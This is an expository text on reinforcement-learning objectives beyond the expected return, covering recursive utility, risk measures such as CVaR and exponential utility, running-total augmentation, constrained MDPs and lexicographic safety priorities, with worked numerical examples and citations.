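The recursion with a maximum inside it ranks policies consistently, although it does not compute the expected maximum. It belongs to a family called recursive utility, which David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced in 1978. In their model, the value at each step is an increasing function of the present reward and the average value at the next step. An agent with such values can care when it learns the outcome of a gamble, even if it cannot use the information.

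Suppose the agent is on the road that pays 5 and has already committed itself to the gamble. A coin decides between 7 and 0. The agent can learn the result either before it receives the 5 or afterwards at C. In both cases, it receives 5 and then 7, or 5 and then 0, with equal probability. Any expected return is therefore the same in both cases. The recursive values differ:

| Operation | Result known before the 5 | Result known at C |
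|---|---|---|
| sum | average of 12 and 5 = 8.5 | 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 |
| maximum | average of 7 and 5 = 6 | max(5, 3.5) = 5 |
| minimum | average of 5 and 0 = 2.5 | min(5, 3.5) = 3.5 |

The agent prefers to learn the result early with a maximum and late with a minimum. With a maximum, it would even choose an early toss for a prize of 6, which is worth 5.5, over a late toss for a prize of 7. In general, the agent prefers early news if its value is a convex function of the next step's average value, and late news if the function is concave. If the function is a straight line, as in the standard model and in AR-MDPs, timing does not matter.

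Kreps and Porteus keep time consistency and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries that resolve at the same time, but they drop the assumption that two lotteries are equally good whenever they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Results that start from lotteries over reward trajectories, such as the derivation of the AR-MDP, do not cover these preferences, because such a lottery does not specify when the agent learns which rewards it will get.

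Since the function is increasing, the update is monotone. If the update is also a contraction, the agent has a memoryless, deterministic policy that is uniformly optimal under its own recursive values. A designer who wants the best single reward therefore has to choose between two objectives. The first is the expected maximum, which the agent can optimise by storing the running maximum in a larger state. The second is the recursive value, which keeps the state small, but the agent may then give up part of a reward for information it cannot use.

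## Risk-sensitive objectives

The expected return doesn't measure how widely the return varies. A designer who cares about this spread can keep the sum of rewards as the return G but maximise something other than its mean. One option is the expected value of f(G) for some function f, which is still an expected utility and so satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Other objectives, such as a penalty for variance, depend on the whole distribution of G and can't be written as the expected value of any single f(G). Objectives of the first type usually require the agent to have memory, and those of the second type can also make it abandon its own plans.

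### Threshold goals

An agent on the two roads that wants to finish with at least 7 has these chances of success at C:

| Road taken | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| pays 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| pays 5 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the roads are equally likely, an agent that gambles only after the worse road succeeds with probability 3/4. Every memoryless policy succeeds with probability 1/2, even if it randomises, because playing safe with higher probability raises the chance of success after the better road by as much as it lowers it after the worse one.

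The agent has no reason to change this plan on arrival if it still counts its total from the start. But a threshold is a poor way to express caution. After the worse road, the agent would give up the safe 4 for a 1% chance of 7 and a 99% chance of losing 1,000, because every total below 7 counts equally as failure.

### A penalty for variance

Bowling and colleagues give an example with a variance penalty. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The objective is the mean of the total reward minus three times its variance.

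| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For any penalty weight above 2, the best policy must depend on the first reward, and it skips a free reward of 1 if the first reward was high. Randomising doesn't help a memoryless agent because randomising adds variance.

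The plan is also not time-consistent. Once the agent has seen the first reward, both of its options are certain. If it recalculates the objective from that point, it has no variance to penalise, so it always chooses the reward of 1. Under the original objective, this policy scores 0.75 instead of 1.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal γ-indifference and propose adding information to the state. The objective also violates independence. A sure total of 2 is better than a sure total of 1, but suppose a fair coin is tossed and heads replaces either total with 1. The objective is then 0.75 for the first option and 1 for the second, so the preference reverses. The agent must therefore remember its past rewards and keep judging the spread of returns as it looked from the start.

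A designer can arrange this with one extra number. The variance of G is the smallest value that E[(G − T)²] takes over all numbers T. Maximising the mean minus λ times the variance is therefore the same as maximising

E[G − λ(G − T)²]

over both the policy and T. For a fixed T this is an expected utility of the total, which an agent that stores its running total can maximise without changing its mind. The designer then tries different values of T. In the example the best one is 1.

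### The exponential exception

Some functions f need no memory. Suppose the agent has already collected c and will collect x. Memorylessness requires f(c + x) and f(x) to rank all lotteries over x in the same way, so they can differ only by a positive affine transformation:

f(c + x) = a(c)f(x) + b(c), with a(c) > 0.

We can set f(0) = 0, which makes b(c) equal to f(c). Swapping c and x leaves the left side unchanged, so

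a(c)f(x) + f(c) = a(x)f(c) + f(x).

Rearranging shows that (a(c) − 1)/f(c) is the same number k for every c with f(c) ≠ 0, so a(c) = 1 + kf(c). If k = 0, then f(c + x) = f(c) + f(x), and a continuous f must be linear. If k ≠ 0, substituting into the first equation gives a(c + x) = a(c)a(x). The only continuous functions with this property are exponentials, so a(c) = e^(−βc) for some β.

An increasing f must then be linear or exponential. Up to a positive factor and an added constant, the exponential form is 1 − e^(−βG) for a risk-averse agent (β > 0) and e^(−βG) for a risk-seeking one (β < 0). The derivation assumes that c and x can take any value. If only a few totals are possible, other functions may also work.

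For a first reward r and a later return G′, the risk-averse version splits into

1 − e^(−β(r + G′)) = (1 − e^(−βr)) + e^(−βr)(1 − e^(−βG′)).

This is an AR-MDP with reward 1 − e^(−βr) and multiplier e^(−βr), the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived from memorylessness.

The results are easier to read as certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that the agent values as much as its lotteries. For exponential utility, the certainty equivalent is −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]. With β = 0.2, the gamble for 7 or 0 is worth a sure 2.36. After the road that pays 5, the same gamble gives a total of 12 or 5, worth a sure 7.36. The agent therefore chooses the safe option after either road. A risk-seeking agent with β below about −0.083 gambles after either road.

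Costs can drive expected utility to minus infinity because a negative reward has a multiplier above 1. Suppose a process costs 1 per step and stops with probability 0.1 after each step, so its expected cost is 10. Each step multiplies the average running product by 0.9e^β, so the expected utility is minus infinity when β is about 0.105 or more. An agent this risk-averse cannot distinguish between two such processes, even if one costs twice as much per step.

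### Discounting changes the attitude to risk

With a discount factor, the exponential of the return becomes

e^(−β(r + γG′)) = e^(−βr) × e^(−(βγ)G′).

After one step, the agent judges the rest of its return with risk aversion βγ instead of β, and after t steps with βγᵗ. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade note in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that dynamic programming still works if it changes the utility function at each step, a method Chung and Sobel published in 1987. The optimal policy is still memoryless but no longer stationary.

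For example, suppose every step offers a choice between a sure 3 and an even chance of 7 or 0, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The agent plans to take the sure 3 for the first nine steps and gamble from then on, because discounting shrinks the later stakes until the gamble's higher mean outweighs its risk. It follows this plan only if it keeps counting steps from the original start, since an agent that restarts the count at each step always takes the sure 3.

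### Which statistics dynamic programming can optimise

Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole distribution of the return instead of only its mean, which might seem to allow other attitudes to risk. Marthe and colleagues study the most favourable case, where the horizon is finite, there is no discounting, and the algorithm knows every distribution exactly. The algorithm works backwards from the end. In each state, it picks the action whose return distribution scores best on the chosen statistic, then passes that distribution to the previous step.

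Dynamic programming on return distributions is guaranteed to find the optimum for only two kinds of continuous statistic, the mean and the exponential utilities, apart from statistics that rank distributions in the same way. For this guarantee to hold, a statistic must satisfy the independence axiom, and adding the same constant to every return in two distributions must not reverse their order. Independence and continuity leave only expected utilities, and the condition on constants restricts the utility function to linear and exponential forms. Quantiles, such as the median, are not continuous, so this argument does not cover them, but they are still ruled out because they violate independence. For the excluded statistics, the best action can depend on rewards already received, which the distribution of future returns does not include.

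Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one. The variance of a policy's return can be calculated with two recursions, one for the mean and one for the mean square. For statistics without such recursions, each return distribution can be approximated by N equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error that grows with the square of the horizon. In their test, with 70 steps, rewards of 0 or 1 and N = 1,000, the error bound for the average of the worst 10% of returns is 24.5, which is very loose for returns between 0 and 70. The measured error also grew quadratically but was smaller than the bound.

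Exponential utility can also serve as a substitute for another objective, one that takes little computation. The designer solves the problem for several values of β, evaluates each resulting policy on the real objective and keeps the best one. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the certainty equivalent is μ − βσ²/2, so the substitute is equivalent to a variance penalty. It also limits the risk of missing a threshold, since for β > 0 the probability of a return of T or less is at most e^(βT)E[e^(−βG)]. But the resulting policies are memoryless, so on the two roads none of them can raise the chance of reaching 7 above 1/2.

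### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and smaller values of α make the objective more cautious. CVaR does not penalise unusually high returns, as a variance penalty does, and it takes into account how bad the failures are, which a threshold does not.

To see how it affects behaviour, suppose the gamble's prize is 10 instead of 7 and α is 1/2. If the roads are equally likely, each policy has four equally likely totals.

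| Policy at C | Totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| always play safe | 4, 4, 9, 9 | 4 |
| always gamble | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 2.5 |
| gamble only after the road that pays 5 | 4, 4, 5, 15 | 4 |
| gamble only after the road that pays 0 | 0, 9, 9, 10 | 4.5 |

If an agent on the worse road plays safe, it is certain to finish in the worst half. Gambling gives it a chance to escape that half, which outweighs the risk of getting nothing. No memoryless policy does better than 4.

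Like the variance penalty, CVaR leads the agent to abandon its original plan. If the agent reaches C by the worse road and recalculates there, the worst half of the gamble gives 0 and the safe action gives 4. It therefore takes the safe action, which lowers its CVaR, measured from the start, to 4.

The repair is again to search over a target T. For any return distribution,

CVaR = max over T of { T − (1/α) E[max(T − G, 0)] }.

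*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) credits Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with using this formula to solve MDPs. For a fixed T, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below T, and the only history it needs is the running total of rewards. With T = 9, the shortfall after the worse road is 5 for the safe action and averages 4.5 for the gamble, so the agent gambles. After the better road, the safe action leaves no shortfall. The average shortfall over both roads is therefore 2.25, and 9 − 2 × 2.25 gives the 4.5 in the table.

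A local search over T can miss the best value. If the agent uses the best policy for each T, the expression in braces is 4 for every T from 4 to 8, rises to 4.5 at T = 9 and then falls. A search that starts at 5 and moves only when the expression increases would stay there. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead try a grid of values. They prove that, with a fine enough grid and a nearly optimal policy for each T, the resulting CVaR is as close as desired to the best one. The designer still has to choose the range of the grid case by case.

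They also solve the opposite problem, maximising the average over the best share α of cases. This objective suits searches for new algorithms or proofs, where one excellent result is valuable and poor ones can be discarded.

### Storing the running total

Ávila Pires and colleagues call the stored quantity the stock. It starts at minus the target, and after each reward it becomes

new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ.

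Without discounting, the stock is the total so far minus the target. Discounting requires dividing the stock by γ at each step, because later rewards count for less. If an agent is 6 short of its target and γ = 0.9, it needs a discounted return of 6/0.9 ≈ 6.67 from the next step onwards to reach it.

Their distributional dynamic programming keeps a distribution of later returns for every pair of a state and a stock. In each pair it chooses the action with the best distribution of stock plus later return. Two conditions on the objective guarantee that this finds an optimal policy over a finite horizon:

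- If one policy's distribution is at least as good as another's from every starting pair, it must still be at least as good when the starting pair is random.
- Multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their order.

CVaR fails the first condition, so it needs the outer search over targets. If an objective violates either condition, there is an environment where an agent that knows the optimal distributions and chooses the action that looks best in each state still gets a suboptimal policy.

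For endless discounted processes, Ávila Pires and colleagues also assume that a small change in the distribution changes the objective at most proportionally. The following table applies these conditions to several objectives, where x is the final total minus the target.

| Objective | f(x) | Finite, undiscounted | Finite, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest mean | x | yes | yes | yes |
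| smallest distance from the target | −\|x\| | yes | yes | yes |
| smallest shortfall | min(x, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| smallest squared distance | −x² | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| best chance of exceeding the target | 1 if x > 0, else 0 | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| exponential utility | 1 − e^(−βx) | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

Exponential utility fails the second condition because, as shown above, the attitude to risk changes with the scale of the return. Storing the time step as well would solve this over a finite horizon.

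It is not known whether the extra assumption for endless processes is necessary, but some form of continuity is. For example, suppose the goal is a discounted return above 0, and an agent can either wait or collect a reward of 1. The agent may again wait for ever, because collecting the reward after any finite delay would still achieve the goal.

Tracking the running total can make the state set very large. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (2024) considers penalties for totals below a threshold t. The agent can stop counting once the total reaches t, so if rewards are whole numbers, the enlarged model needs about t copies of each state. A model with 50 states and a threshold of a million grows to about 50 million states. A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in general, because the paper proves that even with no decisions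 to make, checking whether the expected penalised total reaches a given level is PP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting problems believed to have no efficient algorithms.

Neural networks can avoid listing all the states by generalising between similar totals. Ávila Pires and colleagues built such an agent, DηN, by combining a standard deep Q-learning method with stock augmentation and return distributions. They tested it on small grid worlds and on the Atari game Pong, where a single trained agent could aim for different final scores, which the experimenter chose by setting the initial stock. Similarly, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each apple and minimises its distance from the target collects three apples if its initial stock is −3, and two if it is −2.

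### Limits on the cost of every run

Designers often want to maximise reward while limiting some other quantity, such as the number of collisions. A limit on the average permits an agent to alternate between very cautious and very dangerous runs. For example, an agent meets a limit of 25 collisions per run on average if half of its runs have none and the other half have 50.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the expected excess over a budget b instead:

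E[max(cost − b, 0)] ≤ 0.

Taken literally, this constraint requires the cost never to exceed the budget b, though the algorithm, UCP, allows a small tolerance. UCP subtracts λ times the excess cost from the return. It raises λ when the excess is too high and lowers it otherwise. For a fixed λ, the agent maximises an expected utility of its total reward and cost, so it needs to keep track of the cost so far. The stock starts at −b, and UCP trains with random budgets between 0 and 30 so that a user can change the budget later without retraining.

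The main tests used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that allow an average cost of 25 per run. UCP matched or outperformed earlier methods on all six speed tasks and outperformed them on all sixteen navigation tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also compared several variants, with a budget of 25, on one navigation task in which a car drives to a series of goals.

| Variant | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
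|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit on average cost, no stored total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| limit on average cost, stored total, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| UCP (limit on excess, random budgets) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

Limiting the excess made high-cost runs much rarer but lowered the return somewhat. The simplest variant in the table did best by the benchmark's criterion, which is the highest return with an average cost below 25. It also beat 29.08, the highest earlier result that Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite. So on this task, the improvement over earlier methods seems to come mostly from the underlying learning algorithm, while the new constraint shortens the tail of high-cost runs.

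The experiments also depart from the theory, which divides the stock by γ at every step. This division inflates early costs. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 grows to about 150 after 500 steps. UCP performed much better with a plain running total, even though it still discounted future returns. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation.

### Measuring risk step by step

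All of these objectives measure risk once, on the total. A designer can instead apply a risk measure ρ at every step, inside the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ ρ(r + γV(s′)),

where ρ turns the uncertain value after action a into a single number. If ρ is CVaR, this is equivalent to planning for worst-case transitions, with an adversary who can multiply the probability of each next state by up to 1/α. With γ below 1, some stationary deterministic policy is therefore optimal from every state, and the agent never wants to change its plan.

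In the example with a prize of 10, the step-by-step agent values the gamble at 0 and the safe action at 4, so it always chooses the safe action. It misses the advantage of gambling after the worse road because it never compares that road with the better one when choosing at C.

Caution also accumulates over many steps. If ten coin tosses each pay 10 or 0, the mean total is 50, and the average of the worst half of totals is about 37.7. A step-by-step agent with α = 1/2 assumes the bad result on every toss, so it values the whole series at 0 and would prefer a sure reward of 1. Designers using such a measure may therefore need a larger α for longer tasks, or for the same task with shorter time steps.

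Without discounting, an agent with exponential utility gets the same certainty equivalent whether it evaluates the total reward directly or works backwards step by step. Its choices are therefore time-consistent even if it doesn't store the total so far. With discounting, the two methods can produce different policies. In the repeated choice between a sure 3 and an even chance of 7 or 0, an agent that evaluates the discounted total starts gambling after nine steps, while one that works step by step applies the same β throughout and always takes the sure 3.

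## Constraints, strict priorities and incomplete preferences

A risk measure still assigns each policy a single number. A designer who cares about several quantities, such as a taxi's speed and safety, may prefer to keep a separate reward for each. The designer can then put limits on some of the expected returns, give one reward strict priority over another, or leave some pairs of policies unranked.

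### Limits on expected returns

A constrained MDP has several rewards r₀, r₁, …, rₙ on the same states and actions. Vᵢ is a policy's expected return under rᵢ from a given starting distribution. The agent maximises V₀ subject to Vᵢ ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n, where the designer chooses the thresholds θᵢ.

In the example with two roads, suppose the agent must receive a 7 with probability at least 0.2. The second reward is 1 if the agent receives a 7 and 0 otherwise, so the expected return from this reward is the probability of receiving a 7.

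| Policy at C | Chance of a 7 | Expected reward at C | Meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| always play safe | 0 | 4 | no |
| gamble with probability 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.8 | yes |
| always gamble | 0.5 | 3.5 | yes |

The best policy gambles just often enough to meet the limit. No deterministic memoryless policy that meets it earns more than 3.5 on average. A deterministic policy with memory can use the road in place of a coin flip. If the roads are equally likely and the agent gambles after only one of them, it gets a 7 with probability 0.25 and earns 3.75 on average.

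Memory never improves on the best randomised memoryless policy, since a memoryless policy can match the occupancy measure of any policy with memory. The linear programme for the occupancy measure has one constraint per state, and each limit adds another. It has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most one extra action per limit across all states. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

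A constrained problem may have no uniformly optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal from every starting state. Suppose half of the runs start in another state, D, which always yields 7. These runs satisfy the constraint on their own, so the agent should always play safe at C. If D never yields 7, the agent must gamble at C with probability 0.8 to make up for the runs that start in D. The best policy at C therefore depends on what happens in runs that never reach C. An agent that reapplied the constraint on reaching C would gamble with probability 0.4 in both cases, and so depart from its original plan.

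Banning randomisation can halve the best achievable return. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with two states and an agent that cares only about its next reward. The agent maximises its expected main reward, but its expected second reward must not be negative. In the left state, staying earns 0 under both rewards, while moving right earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. In the right state the agent can only stay, which earns 1 under both. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51 and otherwise on the right, the best policy nearly always moves right from the left state and has an expected main return of 0.98. The only deterministic memoryless policy that meets the constraint stays on the left and gets 0.49.

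Deterministic policies are also hard to find. Szepesvári proves that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, by turning a map of one-way streets into a constrained MDP. Each junction is a state, each street out of it is an action, and leaving home earns 1. If there are N junctions, a tour that visits each of them once brings the agent home every N steps and earns 1/(1 − γᴺ). No other deterministic policy earns exactly this amount, so setting both a lower and an upper limit there forces the agent to follow such a tour. Deciding whether one exists is a classic NP-complete problem. For randomised policies, the linear programme avoids this difficulty as long as all the rewards share a discount factor. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that the problem becomes NP-hard again when the discount factors differ.

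### Which axioms a limit violates

Bowling and colleagues trace these failures to the axioms with an example in which two actions, L and R, produce four histories.

| History | Main reward | Limited reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The expected limited reward must be at least 0. Lottery A gives RL or RR with equal probability, and lottery B gives LL for certain. A is better because it meets the limit exactly and B does not. If a fair coin is tossed and each lottery is replaced with RR on heads, both mixtures meet the limit, with expected main rewards of 0.25 for A's mixture and 0.5 for B's. B's mixture is now better, and this reversal violates independence. Mixing in the safe history RR makes the risk of LL allowable, just as runs from D allowed the agent to play safe at C.

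Continuity fails too. Let B′ be an even chance of LR or RR. It meets the limit with a main reward of 0, so it ranks below A and above LL. A mixture of A and LL breaks the limit if LL has any probability at all, so every such mixture is worse than B′, while A alone is better. No mixture is exactly as good as B′. (The paper uses RR in place of LL here, but by its own table RR meets the limit.)

### Why one fixed penalty is not enough

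A designer might hope to replace the limit with a bonus for satisfying it. The Lagrangian method gives each policy the score

V₀ + λ(V₁ − θ₁),

where the multiplier λ is at least 0. If an opponent chooses λ to make the score as low as possible, a policy that meets the limit scores V₀ and one that breaks it scores minus infinity. The constrained problem is the same as maximising this worst-case score.

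For any fixed λ, the score is, apart from a constant, the expected return of an ordinary MDP with reward r₀ + λr₁. At C, the safe action scores 4 − 0.2λ and the gamble scores 3.5 + 0.3λ. The agent should always play safe if λ is below 1 and always gamble if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 both actions score 3.8, which is the constrained optimum. This value of λ is also the rate at which the optimum falls as the required probability rises, so raising that probability from 0.20 to 0.21 lowers the expected reward by 0.01.

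But at λ = 1 every policy at C is optimal, including the one that always plays safe and never gets a 7. A standard algorithm would probably return a deterministic policy, which would be wrong here. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but an opponent who adapts can exploit any strategy except the uniform one. The agent likewise needs the one mixture against which the opponent cannot gain by changing λ.

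Learning algorithms therefore adjust the policy and the multiplier together, as UCP does. The relative speed of the two adjustments matters. Szepesvári simulated an agent with one state and two actions that had to use the first action at least half the time, but otherwise as rarely as possible. When λ changed quickly and the policy slowly, the policy settled on the right value, though slowly and with oscillations. When λ changed slowly and the policy quickly, the policy kept swinging between always and never using the first action, because it had time to reach the deterministic optimum for the current λ. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers that use two speeds change λ slowly and the policy quickly. His case against this rests on a heuristic argument and one tiny example, and he had seen no complete analysis of the alternative. A designer can also save the policies from many rounds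 of training and draw one at random for each run, which produces the required mixture even if the policy swings during training.

### Hausner's theorem

Penalties and limits with a positive tolerance both allow an agent to take some risk for a large enough gain. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach a target near an unsafe region. Its objectives are a short path and low risk, where risk is the share of the path inside the region. With either a penalty or a limit above zero, the agent cuts through the region to shorten its path. If reducing risk has strict priority over saving distance, the agent goes round.

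Strict priorities violate continuity but can satisfy the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner described all such preferences in 1954. As Shakerinava and colleagues restate his theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if one can assign each outcome a list of d numbers such that the better lottery always has the lexicographically larger expected list. Lexicographic order, like alphabetical order, compares two lists by the first entry in which they differ. With d = 1 this is ordinary expected utility.

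The lists are unique up to a transformation u ↦ Au + b, where A is a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. The designer can therefore rescale each entry and add any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower one. These additions don't change the ranking because a lower entry counts only when the higher ones are equal.

A finite d is guaranteed when there are finitely many outcomes, but it is an extra assumption when trajectories can have any length. For example, an agent might, for every n, put any increase in the chance of n + 1 rounds of a game ahead of every consideration about n rounds or fewer. This agent satisfies the three axioms but needs infinitely many priorities, one for each number of rounds.

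### Lexicographic MDPs

Adding memorylessness gives a vector version of the AR-MDP. For an event e followed by a trajectory τ,

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of d rewards and Γ(e) is a lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries, or zero if e is terminal. The proof is the one for scalar rewards, with Hausner's transformation in place of the positive affine one. Earlier work on lexicographic MDPs usually assumed a diagonal matrix, which keeps the priorities separate. Entries below the diagonal let the later return of a high priority affect the score of a lower one.

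Safety provides a natural use for them. The safety-first axiom says that there is a disaster so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. Together with continuity among the safe lotteries, this reduces the list to two entries. The first is minus the probability of disaster. The second is the expected utility, with a disaster counting as 0. For a sequence of events, each non-terminal event has the matrix

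| | Later first entry | Later second entry |
|---|---|---|
| **First entry** | 1 | 0 |
| **Second entry** | r(e) | γ(e) |

and the reward list (0, r(e)). The second entry of the return is then (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ), where 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability of remaining safe. If disaster follows for certain, this factor is 0 and the reward r(e) disappears. An agent cannot collect points on its way to a disaster and keep them.

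Shakerinava and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along a row of states for four steps, and some of the states carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one state, the agent turns away from a high reward because the route to it is more dangerous. From another, both directions are equally dangerous, so the agent chooses the one with the higher total reward. A planner needs to know both the chance of disaster and the total reward for every action.

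### Optimal policies with strict priorities

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP has a stationary, deterministic and uniformly optimal policy if all diagonal entries of Γ are below 1. The proof handles one priority at a time. The first entry alone defines an ordinary scalar problem, and in each state we keep only the actions with the highest value in that problem. Every policy that uses only these actions has the same first entry, so the first entry contributes a known constant to the second for each transition. We add this constant to the second reward, solve another scalar problem with the remaining actions, and repeat this for each later entry.

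The theorem does not cover the safety-first model, whose matrix has a 1 in the top left corner. This entry has to be 1 because a disaster must have the same utility however many events precede it. If it were 0.99, a disaster 500 steps away would count less than 1% as much as an immediate one, and the agent would have a reason to postpone it. The May 2025 preprint does not resolve this case.

It can be closed if every γ(e) is below 1. Let D(s) be the lowest probability of disaster that any policy achieves from s, with D = 1 after a disaster. We keep only the actions for which the average of D over next states equals D(s). If a policy uses only these actions, the average of D after n steps is still D(s). This average includes the full probability of a disaster within n steps, so that probability is at most D(s) for every n, and the policy is as safe as possible. The remaining problem is an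 ordinary one with rewards (1 − D(s′))r(e) and multipliers below 1, so the earlier proof applies.

This repair works because the first priority is to avoid something. If the first priority is instead to reach a goal, waiting one more step does not lower the best achievable chance of reaching it, so waiting passes the first test. Suppose the only path to the goal has a toll, and the second priority is to save money. An agent that keeps every action that passes the first test will wait forever to avoid the toll and never reach the goal.

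### The price of refusing trade-offs

A delivery robot with a strict priority on safety would never leave its garage if each delivery carried a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident and staying there carried none, because no number of deliveries could compensate for the added risk. Even where some risk is unavoidable, two actions rarely have exactly the same risk, so the lower priority hardly ever affects the choice.

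Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people would not trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon. One possible use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox. This seems a better fit than road safety, since a system can often stay inside a sandbox with certainty and still do useful work.

They also concede that ordinary rewards may be enough when the environment is known. In a finite model, deterministic policies that differ in risk differ by at least some minimum amount. If this minimum is 0.001 and returns differ by at most 10, any penalty above 10,000 for a disaster produces the same choices as strict priority. In another environment with the same range of returns, the minimum might be 0.000001, and the penalty would have to exceed 10 million. No single penalty works in every environment, but a designer who knows the environment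 can choose one that is large enough for it.

Exact comparison is even harder when risks must be estimated. A learning agent's estimates of two equal risks are almost never exactly equal, so noise would determine the choice and the second reward would have no influence. Treating small differences as ties would give the second reward some influence, but it can violate transitivity. For example, risks of 0.010 and 0.014 might tie, and so might 0.014 and 0.018, while 0.010 is preferred to 0.018. Wray and colleagues (2015) instead allowed each objective some slack, which brings back a limited trade-off.

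In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) study guarantees on regret, the total return that an agent loses while it learns. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put safety before reward when learning from existing data, for physical systems in which unsafe trial and error is unacceptable. They argue that methods which balance safety against reward often lack a mechanism to stop safety from drifting.

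### A weaker form of independence

Constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic MDPs violate only continuity and still have simple optimal policies. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that part of independence is also unnecessary. Its condition, consistency, requires only that if A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with C is at least as good as B mixed with C in the same proportions, so mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but may not reverse it.

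Suppose a designer ranks safe lotteries by expected reward and unsafe ones only by their probability of disaster, with every safe lottery ahead of every unsafe one. The designer prefers a safe reward of 2 to a safe reward of 1, but becomes indifferent between them if both carry a 1% chance of disaster. This ranking violates independence but satisfies consistency. Under the safety-first axiom, the reward of 2 would still be better. The constrained example with four histories violates even consistency, the weaker condition, because the preference there reverses.

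Colaço Carr and colleagues consider processes with a finite horizon, in which the probabilities of the next observation may depend on the entire past. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a better lottery over complete trajectories. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if preferences over these lotteries are complete, transitive and consistent. To show that a policy is optimal, it is enough to check that no single change of action improves the lottery after any history. The proof works backwards from the last step, and consistency ensures that improving what follows each observation cannot make the mixture over observations worse. The Bellman equation is the special case in which the preferences come from rewards.

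Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that some policy is optimal at every time step. In one counterexample, the designer likes a certain action if one particular first observation is certain to occur, and dislikes it otherwise. Before the first step the observation is still random, so the best plan never takes the action. Once that observation has occurred, the best policy takes the action, so no policy can be optimal at both times.

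The guaranteed policy may depend on the whole history. A smaller summary is enough only if some action is optimal after all histories of the same length that share the summary. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that this holds under two conditions. First, the summary must determine the probabilities of the next observation, and the summary and that observation together must determine the next summary. Second, the preferences must satisfy the same axioms and depend only on the weighted frequencies of summaries and actions.

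### Preferences with gaps

All these results require the designer to rank every pair of lotteries that the environment can produce. Robert Aumann studied utility without this completeness axiom in 1962. A simple way to get incomplete preferences is to keep several returns and prefer one policy to another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

Suppose a taxi can offer trip X, with scores of 4 for speed and 1 for comfort, or trip Y, with scores of 1 and 4, and neither is better. If X is improved to X⁺, with scores of 5 and 2, then X⁺ is better than X but still neither better nor worse than Y. If the passenger had been indifferent between X and Y, any improvement to X would have made it better than Y.

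When preferences are incomplete, there may be no policy that is at least as good as all others, so we can only look for an undominated policy, one that no other policy beats. Such policies are easy to find when the returns are discounted sums with the same discount factor. If we give each return a positive weight and add them up, we get an ordinary MDP, which has a stationary, deterministic and uniformly optimal policy. This policy is undominated from every state, because any policy that beat it would have a higher weighted sum.

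Without fixed weights, an agent can end up worse off through a series of choices that are each acceptable. Suppose it holds X⁺ and can exchange it for Y, then later exchange Y for X. It has no preference against either exchange, but after both it holds X, which is worse than X⁺. An undominated plan remains undominated at every state it reaches, because an improvement there would improve the whole plan, but a plan made of undominated steps can itself be dominated. To avoid this, the agent has to look ahead and remember which plan it chose, or settle on weights at the beginning, which fills the gaps in its preferences.

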